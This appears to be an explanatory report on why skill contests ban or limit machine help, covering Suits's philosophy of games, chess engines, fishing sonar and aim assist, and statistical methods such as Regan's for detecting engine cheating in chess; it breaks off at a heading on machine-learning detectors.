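# Machine assistance in skill-based competitions: why it is banned or limited, and how the rules are enforced

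## What a skill contest tests and how machines can do part of the work

Machine assistance in a competition is the use of a device or program to do part of the perceiving, deciding or acting that a competitor would otherwise do. Organisers of skill-based contests differ widely in which assistance they allow. Chess authorities forbid players to consult a computer during a game. Bass fishing leagues in the United States allow a controversial kind of sonar at some events and restrict or forbid it at others. The makers of many shooting games build aiming help into the game.

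A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997, and today's engines are far stronger than any human player. Stockfish, one of the best, is free. An engine lists promising moves, each with a number showing which side is better and by how much. *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) gives +0.46 as typical of a small advantage to White and −2.00 as typical of a decisive advantage to Black. Broadcasts of top games display these numbers beside the board, so an amateur at home may know the best next move when the grandmasters do not, though without being able to explain why it is best. A player who secretly looked at the same display could also know the best move without being able to explain it.

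Forward-facing sonar, also called live sonar, uses sound echoes to show an angler a live picture of the fish and structure around the boat. Older fish finders could show where fish were, but with this kind the angler can mount the sensor on a small electric motor, turn it to look around, watch a particular fish move, see the lure on the same screen and cast straight at the fish. A full setup costs about $2,500, according to ABC News' *Some anglers praise forward-facing sonar, others say high-tech fishing ruins a day* (2026), and takes some learning. Many people fish with it for pleasure, but it becomes a problem for rule-makers in tournaments, where anglers compete for prize money on the weight of their catch.

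Aim assist is a function built into a shooting game that helps controller players keep their aim on a target. In these games, the player moves a crosshair onto an opponent and fires. Players usually use either a mouse and keyboard or a controller with two thumbsticks, and precise aiming is harder with a thumbstick than with a mouse. To compensate, the game may slow the crosshair down when it comes close to an opponent or drag it slightly along with the target. Aim assist is part of the game as released, whereas an aimbot is unauthorised software or hardware that aims for the player. Game companies treat using an aimbot as cheating.

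Outside a contest, a person who wanted to know the best move, or wanted a fish for dinner, would use the tool that worked best. Competitors are often not allowed to, and the most widely used explanation for this comes from the philosophy of games.

### Suits's definition of a game

Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo in Canada, developed his account of games in papers of 1967 and 1973. Its best-known version is in his book *The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) notes that most later philosophy of sport starts from his definitions, sometimes only to dispute them. Suits summarised playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four elements: a goal, a restricted set of means, the rules that restrict them, and an attitude towards those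 rules.

The goal of a game is a result that can be described without mentioning the game. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) called this the pre-lusory goal, from *ludus*, the Latin for game. In golf it is a ball in the cup, and in a foot race it is crossing the finish line before the others. Anyone can achieve this without playing, for instance by dropping the ball into the cup by hand. Winning is a different goal because it exists only within the game. A runner who cuts across the infield may reach the line first but has not won the race.

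The two goals are separated by a set of constitutive rules, which forbid easier ways to the goal and thereby make the activity the game it is. Suits gives the example of boxing. If all that mattered were keeping an opponent on the canvas for a count of ten, shooting him would work better than punching him. Suits distinguished constitutive rules from rules of skill, such as the advice to keep one's eye on the ball, which a player can ignore and still be playing, though badly. On his view, someone who breaks a constitutive rule is no longer playing the game.

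*What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) argues that chess fits too, even though its rules define checkmate, because arranging the pieces so that the enemy king has no escape is different from winning. A player could produce that arrangement by illegally sliding a knight along a diagonal. Using an engine is a subtler case of the same kind. Every move is legal and the checkmate is real, but the player breaks the rules by getting the moves from the engine.

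Players must also accept the rules, and do so because this makes the game possible. Suits called this the lusory attitude. Most prohibitions in ordinary life have some further purpose. In his example, runners could safely cross the infield, but they keep off it because otherwise there would be no race to run. *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from Suits's *The Grasshopper* reprinted by the book's publisher, tells a story about what happens without this attitude. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, play golf, tennis and chess while breaking every rule they can break with impunity. Their golf balls propel themselves under radar control. This works for a time, but in a chess match one of them moves his queen illegally, the other pockets it, one king ends up glued to the board, and the two men come to blows. By then, no arrangement of the pieces could count as a win for either of them.

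### Why efficiency is no defence

A short dialogue in *The Elements of Sport* presents a problem for anyone who defends a tool by its results. Smith is travelling from A to C for a concert, and Jones is racing Robinson over the same route. The quickest way runs through B, but a rule forbids it. Smith asks Jones to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular wish to be at C; he wants to get there before Robinson without going through B. The time saved by going through B gives Smith an excellent argument against the rule, but it doesn't give Jones one, because his race excludes saving time that way.

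Suits raised an objection to his own view. Golfers try to get the ball in the hole in as few strokes as possible and choose their clubs accordingly, so it is odd to describe golf as a choice of inefficient means. He answered by separating two goals. A golf club is a poor tool for getting a ball into a hole, but it is indispensable for winning at golf, and a good player uses it as effectively as the rules allow. The permitted means can therefore be ranked by efficiency, but efficiency cannot determine which means the rules should permit. Suits even imagined a homing device that gave a golfer a hole in one every time. No other way of getting balls into holes could be more efficient, but the game would disappear if golfers used it.

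Every constitutive rule still allows some fairly efficient means, so this is not an argument against equipment in general. Suits treated the choice of where to draw the line as a craft. If the rules are too loose, winning becomes too easy and the game turns dull. If they are too tight, nobody can play, as in his example of a race in which runners may not leave the track but the finish line lies somewhere off it. Between these extremes, his definition leaves the choice open, so it does not settle whether a game should allow sonar or aim assist.

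Suits thought people play games to exercise capacities that ordinary life gives them little or no chance to use, and he added that a good golf swing has no use outside golf. A skill contest tests how well people can reach a goal by the means its rules allow. If the organisers change the means, they change the ability the contest tests, even if the goal stays the same. A marathon that allowed bicycles would still have a finish line and a winner, but it would test cycling instead of running.

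The same separation of goals explains why forbidden help tempts people who know it is forbidden. Suits observed that a golfer who lies about the score may take home the trophy without having won anything. Such a player has replaced the aim of winning with the aim of getting the prize. Nguyen, in *Games*, similarly distinguishes the goal of a game, which players pursue while they play, from their purpose in playing, which may be fun, exercise, fame or money. Undetected cheating can serve the purpose of a professional who plays for prize money, but someone who plays for the struggle would get nothing out of it.

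Philosophers have objected that unwritten conventions, as well as rules, shape games, and that a player can break some rules and still be playing. Nguyen also holds that Suits described one important kind of game and missed others, such as children's games of make-believe. Chess, tournament fishing and competitive shooting games belong to the kind Suits described.

### Perceiving, deciding and acting

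A competitor has to perceive the situation, decide what to do and then do it, and a machine can take over work at any of these steps. Sorting machines by the step they take over helps to compare ones as different as a sonar screen and a chess program. This division is the report's own and doesn't come from Suits or any rulebook.

Forward-facing sonar takes over the task of perception by showing anglers where fish are in water too deep or murky for anyone to see them. The angler still has to choose a lure, place the cast, get the fish to bite and bring it into the boat.

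A chess engine can choose a player's moves, and choosing moves is nearly all that chess tests. Both players can already see the whole board, so a machine has no hidden information to reveal. Dexterity is not tested either, since, as Suits noted, people can play chess by post or by calling out their moves. A player who follows an engine move by move therefore contributes almost none of the skill that the game tests.

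Aim assist takes over some of the acting. The player spots the opponent, chooses whether to fight, brings the crosshair near the target and pulls the trigger, while the software does part of the fine aiming. Suits's homing golf ball and an aimbot take over all of the acting.

These categories sometimes overlap. A live picture of a bass turning away from a lure also helps the angler decide what to try next, and a crosshair that slows down near an opponent can reveal that someone is there. The categories also don't specify how much of the work a machine does, which has to be measured.

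### Help during play and help in preparation

Assistance during play is help that a competitor uses while the contest is running. The same machine can also help beforehand, in training or planning, and rules often treat these two kinds of help differently.

Chess bans outside help from the start of the game. *Article 11* of the Laws of Chess, issued by the international chess federation (FIDE), prohibits players from using notes, sources of information or advice "during play". It also prohibits them from having an electronic device in the playing venue unless the arbiter, the official in charge, has approved it. According to FIDE, these Laws came into force on 1 January 2023. FIDE (2026) reported that its Council sent a draft revision for further discussion in August.

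Before the game, the same players rely heavily on engines. Wilkenfeld writes that leading grandmasters keep them running around the clock and may arrive with the first fifteen moves or more worked out. Judit Polgár, who ranked eighth in the world in 2005, told him that by the early 2000s a player who did without engines would fall behind. A grandmaster who plays a prepared line may therefore be making moves that a machine chose weeks earlier. The Laws require the player to remember those moves and to find the next one alone once the opponent departs from them. Those who want to make preparation less valuable can change the game instead of policing how players prepare. Bobby Fischer, the American world champion of the early 1970s, devised a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so that long memorised openings are of no use.

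Preparation and competition are harder to separate in fishing, because what an angler learns about a lake before a tournament remains useful once it starts. So when B.A.S.S., which runs the Bassmaster tournaments, bans live sonar at an event, the ban also covers the official practice period. The issue barely comes up with aim assist, because although a player can train with it, it helps only at the moment of aiming.

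### Four kinds of rule

Organisers who face a new machine have four basic options:

- They can ban it, as FIDE bans engines during play.
- They can limit it by amount or by time. B.A.S.S. allows each angler one live sonar transducer, the part that sends and receives the sound, and no more than 55 inches of screen in total. Major League Fishing, a rival organisation, lets anglers on its Bass Pro Tour use the technology in one of three periods a day, which they must name in advance, according to The Bass Cast's *Everything you need to know about MLF's 2026 forward-facing sonar rules*.
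- They can give everyone the same help. Major League Fishing lifts its restriction at events where all the anglers compete in identical boats that the league supplies.
- They can open a separate category. In the Computer Chess Championship engines play only other engines, and in "advanced" or "centaur" chess, which Kasparov has long promoted, both human players may consult a computer throughout the game.

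Organisers can also combine these approaches. In the 2026 season of its Elite Series, B.A.S.S. permits live sonar at no more than five of the nine regular events, chosen at random. It keeps its equipment limits at those events and bans live sonar at the rest. Aim assist is harder to place on the list. Developers typically give it to all controller players but no mouse players, so the help is equal only when everyone in a match uses the same type of input device.

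## How much a chess engine helps, and the forms of chess that allow it

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with results. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen was the highest-rated human, with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish is rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a group that tests engines by playing them against each other. On those figures, the best engine is almost 850 points ahead of the best human.

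The difference between two players' ratings gives an expected score, which is the average number of points per game when a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)). Equal players expect 0.5 each. A player rated 200 points higher than the opponent expects 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects 0.91. Against Stockfish, Carlsen would expect about 0.0075, the equivalent of three draws and 197 losses in 200 games. The rating gap between them is about the same as the gap between Carlsen and a good club player.

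The exact size of the gap between top engines and people is uncertain, because Elo ratings compare players who meet each other and top engines now rarely play people. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rated the same version of Stockfish 4093 on a list for Fischer's shuffled chess and 3829 on a list for a related variant, and advised readers to consult several lists. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that their program, on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Later versions are stronger, and the developers say Stockfish beats any human even on old or cheap hardware, so a player who wants to cheat needs only a phone and a few seconds.

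### What one or two engine moves are worth

A cheat who copied every engine move would play far above any human level and be easy to suspect. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) measured how much a player gains from much less help.

In the experiment, two copies of Stockfish played each other, both set to 1500 Elo, roughly the level of someone past the beginner stage. A third copy, set to 3190, monitored the game and could choose a limited number of White's moves, after each of which White went back to playing at 1500. Keren averaged the results over a million games for each condition.

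| Help given to White | White's average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| Five moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One well-chosen move | 0.705 |
| Two well-chosen moves | 0.822 |

Under the Elo formula, a player about 150 points stronger than the opponent is expected to score 0.705, and a player about 265 points stronger is expected to score 0.822. So two moves from the engine gave a larger advantage than Carlsen has over most other grandmasters in the world's top hundred. Help at random points made little difference, because in most positions the weaker player's own move is good enough.

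People would probably gain less than this. Keren compared the engine games with games between humans and found that humans scored about 0.08 less from equally good positions, because they failed to win some winning positions. Subtracting that leaves about 0.63 for one consultation and 0.74 for two. The helper in the experiment also followed the whole game and chose when to step in, which would be hard for a player relying on a hidden phone to copy. A grandmaster also makes fewer large mistakes for an engine to correct than a player rated 1500 does. Even so, 0.74 would be a very large advantage between otherwise equal players.

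This makes even a small allowance of engine help unworkable in chess. B.A.S.S. can limit anglers to one sonar transducer and still have a fishing contest, but two engine consultations per game could determine the result of many chess games. Organisers also can't rely on detecting players afterwards if they cheat on only a few moves. In simulations, *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) found almost no chance of detecting five or fewer assisted moves per game from the moves alone, even over a 40-game match.

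### The ban during play and the freedom before it

FIDE's Laws of Chess forbid all consultation, including using notes, taking advice and analysing the game on another board. The ban on electronic devices covers possession as well as use, so an arbiter does not have to prove that a player consulted an engine. A player carrying an unapproved device in the playing venue loses the game unless the event's regulations set a milder penalty. Organisers may let players keep a phone in a bag if the phone is completely switched off and the bag stays where the arbiter has agreed. FIDE wrote its regulations for official online events to match the Laws wherever possible, but online players need a device to play.

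Players may use an engine to prepare for a game, as leading grandmasters do, and to check the game afterward, which many do within minutes.

The usual reason for allowing engines in preparation is that a chess game tests what players can do unaided at the board. On this view, studying with an engine is like studying with a book or a coach, because the player still has to recall and apply the lesson alone. Both players can also download the same free program. In practice, nobody could enforce a ban on engines in players' homes.

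Critics complain that this preparation already makes results depend more on memory and the patience to check computer lines, and less on invention at the board. If both players know the same analysis, they can reach an equal position on move 20, or even a draw, before either has had to think of a move. Defenders can answer that players memorised openings long before computers, but an engine makes the memorised moves much more reliable.

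The number of draws in top-level chess is weaker evidence for this complaint than it looks. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75 per cent of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, against fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. The column attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes. Engines have helped to train those players, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from better understanding and how much from better memorised openings.

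Fischer's remedy of shuffling the pieces at the start is now part of official chess. In 2026, FIDE recognised a Freestyle Chess World Championship in this format for the first time. Carlsen beat Caruana 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, winning the third game from a lost position.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

In chess, "freestyle" once meant a contest in which players could use engines during the game. These events grew out of advanced chess, which Kasparov promoted after losing to Deep Blue. In June 1998 Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov drew a six-game match 3–3 in León, Spain, each with a computer beside the board. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, one of the skills that ordinary chess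 measures.

In 2005 the Playchess website held a freestyle tournament that anyone could enter, alone or in a team, with any computers they liked. Several grandmasters took part with engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov concluded that their skill in running the programs and questioning the results had outweighed both the grandmasters' chess knowledge and other entrants' greater computing power. Teams of people and machines also did better than Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer.

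People still cite this tournament as proof that a human and a machine together beat a machine alone. It was good evidence about the engines of 2005. No engine passed 2900 points on a Swedish testing association's rating list until June 2006. Engines of that strength made mistakes that a careful person could find by comparing programs or letting them search for longer. Today's engines make far fewer. As late as 2018, a contributor to ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* called the "centaur", a human working with a well-equipped computer, the strongest player on the planet.

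### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, opponents play from home and usually have days to think about a move, so a game can last more than a year. They once sent their moves by post and now mostly enter them on a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use engines throughout, even in its world championship. They may also use databases of past games and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. Arbiters cannot watch players at home for the length of a game, and some organisations allowed engines because they could not enforce a ban. Others still forbid them, including the website Chess.com in its own slow games and the United States Chess Federation in its correspondence events.

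Under the ICCF's rule, winning has become very rare. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. In the 28th, players drew 87 per cent of the games, and the champion, Leonardo Ljubičić of Croatia, won 4 and drew 12 (The Washington Times, 2016). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many tournaments. Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd championship with only two more wins than losses. He acknowledged in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without a win. In the 33rd final, the number of wins rose to nine after a player died, according to posts in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on the TalkChess forum.

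The likely explanation is that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, as most experts have long believed. White's advantage from moving first is too small to win by itself, and two players who both have a strong engine and plenty of time are unlikely to make a losing mistake.

Organisers are trying to make results more varied. In November 2025 Nickel helped launch a 13-player, 78-game tournament to test a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win scores 5–0, and a draw scores 3–1 if one player finishes with more material and 2–2 otherwise. Readers of Nickel's article objected that players would be afraid to sacrifice pieces, and one asked why anyone should change the rules of chess because tools had spoiled this form of it. According to Kaan in *ICCF tries to value draws*, the ICCF has also set up a high-level event with preset openings like those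 used in engine tournaments.

Players describe the remaining skill as research and patience. Ljubičić told an interviewer that success depends on having the time and composure to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent". Edwards used to win by finding moves that the engines of the day undervalued. In one game, both a respected opening book and the engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards chose a different move and reached a winning endgame, although the engines could not search far enough ahead to detect the win. In 2017 Edwards beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new 12th move that seemed at first glance to lose a piece. Edwards had prepared the move before the game and confirmed it by computer.

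According to Edwards, such chances largely disappeared when engines began to evaluate positions with neural networks. A person may still help when the pawns are locked and a plan takes dozens of moves to carry out. Human judgement may also help in choosing between moves that the engine rates almost equally. In *American Chess Magazine*, Edwards (2023) called it "daft" simply to take the top-rated move, and recommended studying how grandmasters had handled similar positions.

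The game Edwards most wanted to win in the final was against Sergey Osipov. He spent nearly forty moves manoeuvring to make Osipov advance one pawn by a single square. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes a post saying that "no computer would consider or find" this sequence. The next step of Edwards's plan would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after fifty such moves. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

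Results like these cannot show directly whether a person with an engine is stronger than the engine alone, because both players have engines and a game can end in a draw even when a person has made a real contribution. But if people still added much, the better players would win more than the occasional game. At the highest level, an opponent with an engine now seems able to neutralise most of what a human partner adds.

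## Detecting engine use from the moves played

Even if investigators never find a player's phone, they can compare the player's moves with an engine's choices. Agreement with the engine proves little by itself, because strong players often find the same moves unaided. Investigators also need to know how often an honest player of the same strength would have chosen the engine's moves in the same positions.

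Nobody had a reliable figure for this in 2006, when Topalov played Vladimir Kramnik for the world championship. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, accused Kramnik of cheating and published figures on how often Kramnik's moves matched the first choice of the chess program Fritz 9. Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* lists what the figures left open, including how long Fritz had run on each move, how many moves were forced and how often a top grandmaster's moves would normally match. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, began working on a sounder method during that match. His method is now the only one FIDE has approved for judging players by their moves.

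### How a rating becomes a probability

Regan's method resembles marking a multiple-choice exam in which each position is a question and every legal move is a possible answer. It leaves out the opening, because players may know those moves by heart. Regan's article for arbiters, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, says that the quicker of the method's two versions counts turns 9 to 60 by default, and that users can adjust this range. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) also mentions removing "book", the opening moves that players know from earlier games.

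An engine evaluates every legal move in a position. The method then converts the gap between each move's evaluation and the best move's into the probability that a player will choose that move. If the engine rates three moves almost equally and the others well below them, each of the three gets about 30 per cent and the others share the remaining 10. If one move is clearly best, it gets nearly all the probability, so playing it is not unusual.

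The probabilities also depend on the player's rating. Regan's model describes players mainly by two numbers, sensitivity and consistency. Sensitivity reflects how well a player can tell a good move from a slightly worse one (lower is better). Consistency reflects how well the player avoids serious mistakes (higher is better). Goldowsky gives a sensitivity of 0.082 and a consistency of 0.515 for a player rated 2700, compared with 0.154 and 0.455 for one rated 1900. By 2022 the model had a third number, related to how deeply a player thinks.

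Regan fitted these numbers to in-person games from 2010 to 2019, all at slow time limits. For each rating from 1025 to 2825, in steps of 25, he used games in which both players were within 10 points of that rating. He used a wider selection at the top and bottom of the scale, presumably because fewer such games exist there.

On average, players rated 1400 play the engine's first choice 39 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent at 2100 and 61 per cent at 2800. The range is narrow, given that a 2800 player would beat a 1400 player in practically every game, partly because everyone finds the obvious moves. Regan calculates that if a fifth of all positions have an obvious best move, the match rate in the other positions runs from almost 25 per cent to just over 50.

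Regan puts the model's error at about 4 per cent for most rating levels. This is a relative error, so a true probability of 50 per cent might come out as 48 or 52.

Regan can also run the calculation in reverse, finding the sensitivity and consistency that best fit a set of moves and converting them into what he calls an intrinsic performance rating. A grandmaster with an official rating of 2500 might have an intrinsic performance rating of 2700 for one tournament. This rating is easy to understand but unreliable when there are few moves, and Regan told Goldowsky that it "does not have forensic standing". In Goldowsky's account, the evidence against a player is a separate z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player's moves differ from what the official rating predicts. Oxera's *Computer move?*, an analysis by an economics consultancy, instead describes the last step of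 the method as comparing the intrinsic performance rating with the official one.

### Screening and the full test

The quicker version of the method, a screening test, counts how often the player's moves match the engine's and measures how much the other moves lost, in hundredths of a pawn. It then compares both results with the average for the player's rating and converts them to the scale of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, so the expected score is 50 at every rating, with a standard deviation of 5. Regan calls 65 an amber alert, 70 orange and 75 red.

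About one honest performance in 750 scores 65 or higher, and about one in 30,000 scores 70 or higher. Since FIDE prize events produce nearly 100,000 performances a year, a few honest players should reach 70 every year. In 2023 Regan found a score of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had taken only 4 points from 9 games.

Arbiters can have screening results within an hour of the end of play, which help them decide whom to watch and check complaints. Engines often change their preferred move as they search, and an opponent who suspects cheating may count a move as a match if the engine preferred it at any point in the search. The screening test runs the engine in the same way for everyone and includes the whole game after the opening, so an accuser can't select only the most suspicious stretch.

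Only the full test is suitable for judging a player. It takes hours of computing per game because it calculates separate probabilities for the positions the player actually faced. Regan writes that it most often shows these positions were easier than average, so a player who looked suspicious in screening turns out to be normal.

The full test computes a z-score for each of three statistics and combines these into one overall score. Move-matching counts how often the player chose the engine's first move. The equal-top-value test also counts moves that the engine rated as highly as its first choice. The average scaled difference measures how much worse the player's moves were than the best ones.

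### A worked example

*Chess Signatures of Play* gives this formula for move-matching:

z = (matches observed − Σp) / √Σp(1 − p)

Here p is the probability that an honest player of that rating chooses the engine's first move in a given position, and Σ means the sum over all positions. The sum of the p values is the expected number of matches. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the number of matches typically differs from the expected number by chance.

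Suppose a player faces 200 positions and the probability p of matching the engine's move is 0.55 in each, which is about average for someone rated 2400. The expected number of matches is 200 × 0.55 = 110. The standard deviation is the square root of 200 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 7.0. If the player matches the engine 138 times, that is 28 more than expected, or about 4 standard deviations (z ≈ 4).

In real games p varies from position to position, and the full test corrects for this. If these 200 positions were easier than average, with p averaging about 0.60, an honest player would match 120 times on average. The same 138 matches would then give a z of only 2.6.

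The formula also treats the positions as independent, but neighbouring moves in a game often belong to the same plan. Regan lowers z by 10 to 15 per cent to allow for this, which would reduce the 4 in the example to about 3.5. To reach a z of 5 after the reduction, the player would need to match the engine's move in about 150 of the 200 positions.

### FIDE's thresholds and the burden of proof

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set three thresholds for the overall z-score:

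| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Online game, no other evidence | 4.25 |
| In-person game, no other evidence | 5.00 |
| Other evidence of cheating available | 2.50, as support |

Under the regulations, a player above the first two thresholds is presumed to have cheated. If FIDE then opens disciplinary proceedings, the player has to show his or her innocence. The regulations do not specify what evidence would be enough. A player could presumably challenge the rating used in the calculation or point out that the analysis counted prepared moves.

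These regulations have applied since 18 November 2024, but FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) shows that the previous edition already contained the presumption. The regulations still appear to be current. FIDE (2025) updated related definitions and its financial and title rules for fair play officials in December 2025, but the decisions it published up to September 2026 include no new edition (FIDE, 2026). The programme of a July 2026 FIDE seminar, announced by the Portuguese chess federation (FPX), still included Regan's system.

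FIDE chose the thresholds to meet "comfortable satisfaction", a standard of proof used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport. FIDE takes this to mean 99 to 99.9 per cent confidence that the player cheated. Because very few players cheat in person, even 99 per cent confidence can take a z of 5, which only about one honest performance in 3.5 million reaches.

### False positives and base rates

About one honest performance in 31,574 would get a z of 4 or higher. The odds that a player with such a score cheated also depend on the base rate (the share of all competitors who cheat), so they are not necessarily 31,573 to 1.

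A hypothetical sample contains 100,000 honest performances and 10 by cheats, all of whom score above the chosen threshold. Its rate of about one cheat per 10,000 players is, according to Regan, the most common estimate for in-person chess.

| Line | Honest performances above it | Cheats above it | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 3 | 135 | 10 | 7% |
| z = 4 | 3 | 10 | 76% |
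| z = 5 | 0.03 | 10 | 99.7% |

Nearly all players flagged at z = 3 are honest. If an organiser punished every player flagged at z = 4, about one in four of those punished would be honest. In a single tournament with 1,000 honest players, the chance that at least one of them reaches z = 3 is about three in four.

Cheating is much more common online, where Regan estimates that between one player in 100 and one in 50 cheats. At the higher rate, 100,000 players would include 2,000 cheaters. Even if only a tenth of them scored above 4, there would be about 200 cheaters above that score and about 3 honest players. FIDE can therefore use a lower threshold online with similar confidence.

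The table assumes that the test catches every cheat, but real tests miss some. Let b be the base rate, t the share of cheats who score above the line and f the share of honest players who do. The chance that a flagged player cheated is then bt / (bt + (1 − b)f). If one player in 10,000 cheats and the line is at z = 5, catching only a tenth of the cheats would lower this chance from 99.7 to about 97 per cent, below FIDE's range.

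By definition, a well-calibrated test gives a z of 5 or more to about one honest performance in 3.5 million, however many cheats it misses. Regan has argued that the share of cheats caught makes no difference, because a less sensitive test would also be less likely to give a high score to a brilliant honest player, but this doesn't seem right for a well-calibrated test.

Other evidence can make a much lower score convincing. About one honest performance in 161 scores 2.50 or higher, so such a score means little alone. But very few players carry a phone during a game, and an honest player who did would be unlikely to also have an unusually good tournament. The other evidence has to be relevant to cheating. Regan's example of irrelevant evidence is a player's green sneakers. Wearing them may be rarer than carrying a phone, but an investigator who treated that as evidence could find something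 equally odd about almost anyone.

Borislav Ivanov, who was rated about 2200, had beaten four grandmasters in one tournament. In 2013, the Bulgarian federation suspended him for four months, relying on both Regan's analysis, which gave a z-score of 5.09, and Ivanov's refusal to let officials inspect his shoes.

### What the method catches badly

The method works best against players who use an engine often. If a player gets help with only a few moves, the other moves dilute the evidence, so a low z-score doesn't prove innocence. Yet Keren found that even one or two consultations can greatly raise the expected score. Oxera concluded that the method is poorly suited to detecting occasional help among top players, who need very little of it.

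Small samples cause a similar problem. In the worked example, the player matched the engine 69 per cent of the time instead of the expected 55. Over 50 positions instead of 200, the same difference would give a z of about 2, and about one honest performance in 44 reaches that score. Regan is comfortable using the bell curve with 50 positions but prefers 100 for screening, which usually takes about four games. A statistical case about a single game is therefore very difficult to make unless the player copied most of the moves.

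Honest players can also score high because their ratings are out of date. Young players improve quickly, and many kept training during the pandemic while playing few rated in-person games. If the player in the example really played at a 2550 level, the expected number of matches would rise from 110 to about 115, and z would fall from 4.0 to about 3.3. Regan has said that his main scientific work during the pandemic was estimating how much young players had improved while their ratings were frozen. This can correct the bias, but the verdict then depends partly on how accurate his estimate is.

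Oxera also cites a 2015 study in which Barnes and Hernandez-Castro analysed 120,000 games from before 2005, when players could hardly have cheated with an engine. They reported that at least 92 players would have looked suspicious under Regan's system. How much this undermines the system depends on the threshold used. By chance alone, about 160 of 120,000 honest games would exceed z = 3, but fewer than one would exceed 4.5, the threshold that Oxera gives for the system. If 92 players exceeded 4.5, the scores were badly calibrated.

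Regan generally replies to such criticism that he deliberately built a cautious system. He accepts that it will miss some cheats in return for a model he can explain and that behaves predictably on new data. He has also resisted making full-test results available on demand during tournaments, because he wants to slow down any "rush to judgment". For scores between 2.50 and 5.00, he expects officials to weigh the statistics alongside everything else they know.

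### How online platforms find cheats

Chess websites have evidence that arbiters at a board do not. Besides the moves, they can record clicks, the time taken for each move and whether the player switches to another window. If this behaviour gives its own z-score, independent of the one from the moves, an investigator can combine the two by adding them and dividing by √2. In Regan's example, two scores of 3.5, each below FIDE's online threshold, combine to about 4.95.

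The largest site, Chess.com, keeps its methods secret so that cheats cannot learn from them. In *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* the company says it uses more than 100 factors from the games, as well as players' behaviour and account data. About 85 per cent of account closures happen automatically. Staff review less clear cases, and a panel of strong players and senior analysts decides cases involving titled players. Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai reviewed the algorithms in 2016, and the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020 after its own review.

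Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts for fair play violations in the first quarter of 2025. It closed about 412,000 in the first quarter of 2026, including 40 belonging to titled players, according to *The Board Report (2026)*. Between those quarters, monthly closures ranged from roughly 105,000 in October (*Fair Play Update*, October 2025) to 136,000 in December (Rozovsky, *Fair Play Update*, 2026). The published figures for ten months of 2025 total about 1.16 million.

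These totals include people who lost on purpose to lower their ratings, and one person may open several accounts. *Fair Play Update (2026)* puts closures at only 0.52 per cent of active users in January 2026, up from 0.48 per cent in December. Chess.com introduced new rules for automatic bans and began focusing on people who cheat soon after opening an account, so the rise may reflect better detection as well as more cheating.

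The company accepts that it closes some honest players' accounts. It says that a much stricter standard of evidence would nearly eliminate such mistakes but let tens of thousands of cheats continue. In early 2025 it granted 0.2 per cent of about 28,000 appeals. Its actual error rate may differ from that figure, because fewer than a tenth of the people whose accounts it closed appealed, and the company judged those appeals itself.

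Chess.com has published more about Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize event for titled players. TarjeiJS's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* reports an estimated cheating rate below 2 per cent at almost every event in the year to March 2024. During that year, 674 players performed well above expectations at least once. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6 per cent of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7 per cent of the 3,666 players who never performed that far above expectations.

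Those percentages correspond to about 24 and 26 people. So about half of the players caught had never stood out by this measure, and the great majority of those who had stood out kept their accounts. An unusually good result justifies a closer look but is weak evidence by itself.

Since September 2025, Chess.com has required all players in its prize events to use Proctor, monitoring software that normally needs two cameras. The company's *Fair Play Update (2025)* for November reported significantly fewer cheating cases in these events since then. Chess.com has an interest in reporting a decline, but most of the titled players whose accounts it closed that month had cheated in ordinary games, where Proctor is not required.

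Lichess, a free site run by a charity, discloses more about its software but less about its recent results. It has published the code of a machine-learning tool for detecting cheats, though it does not say whether it also uses secret tools. Even with the code, outsiders need reliable examples of cheats and honest players to measure how often the tool is wrong. According to *Cheating in online chess*, the site marked 61,000 accounts as cheats in 2022 and 72,000 in 2023.

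### Machine-learning detectors
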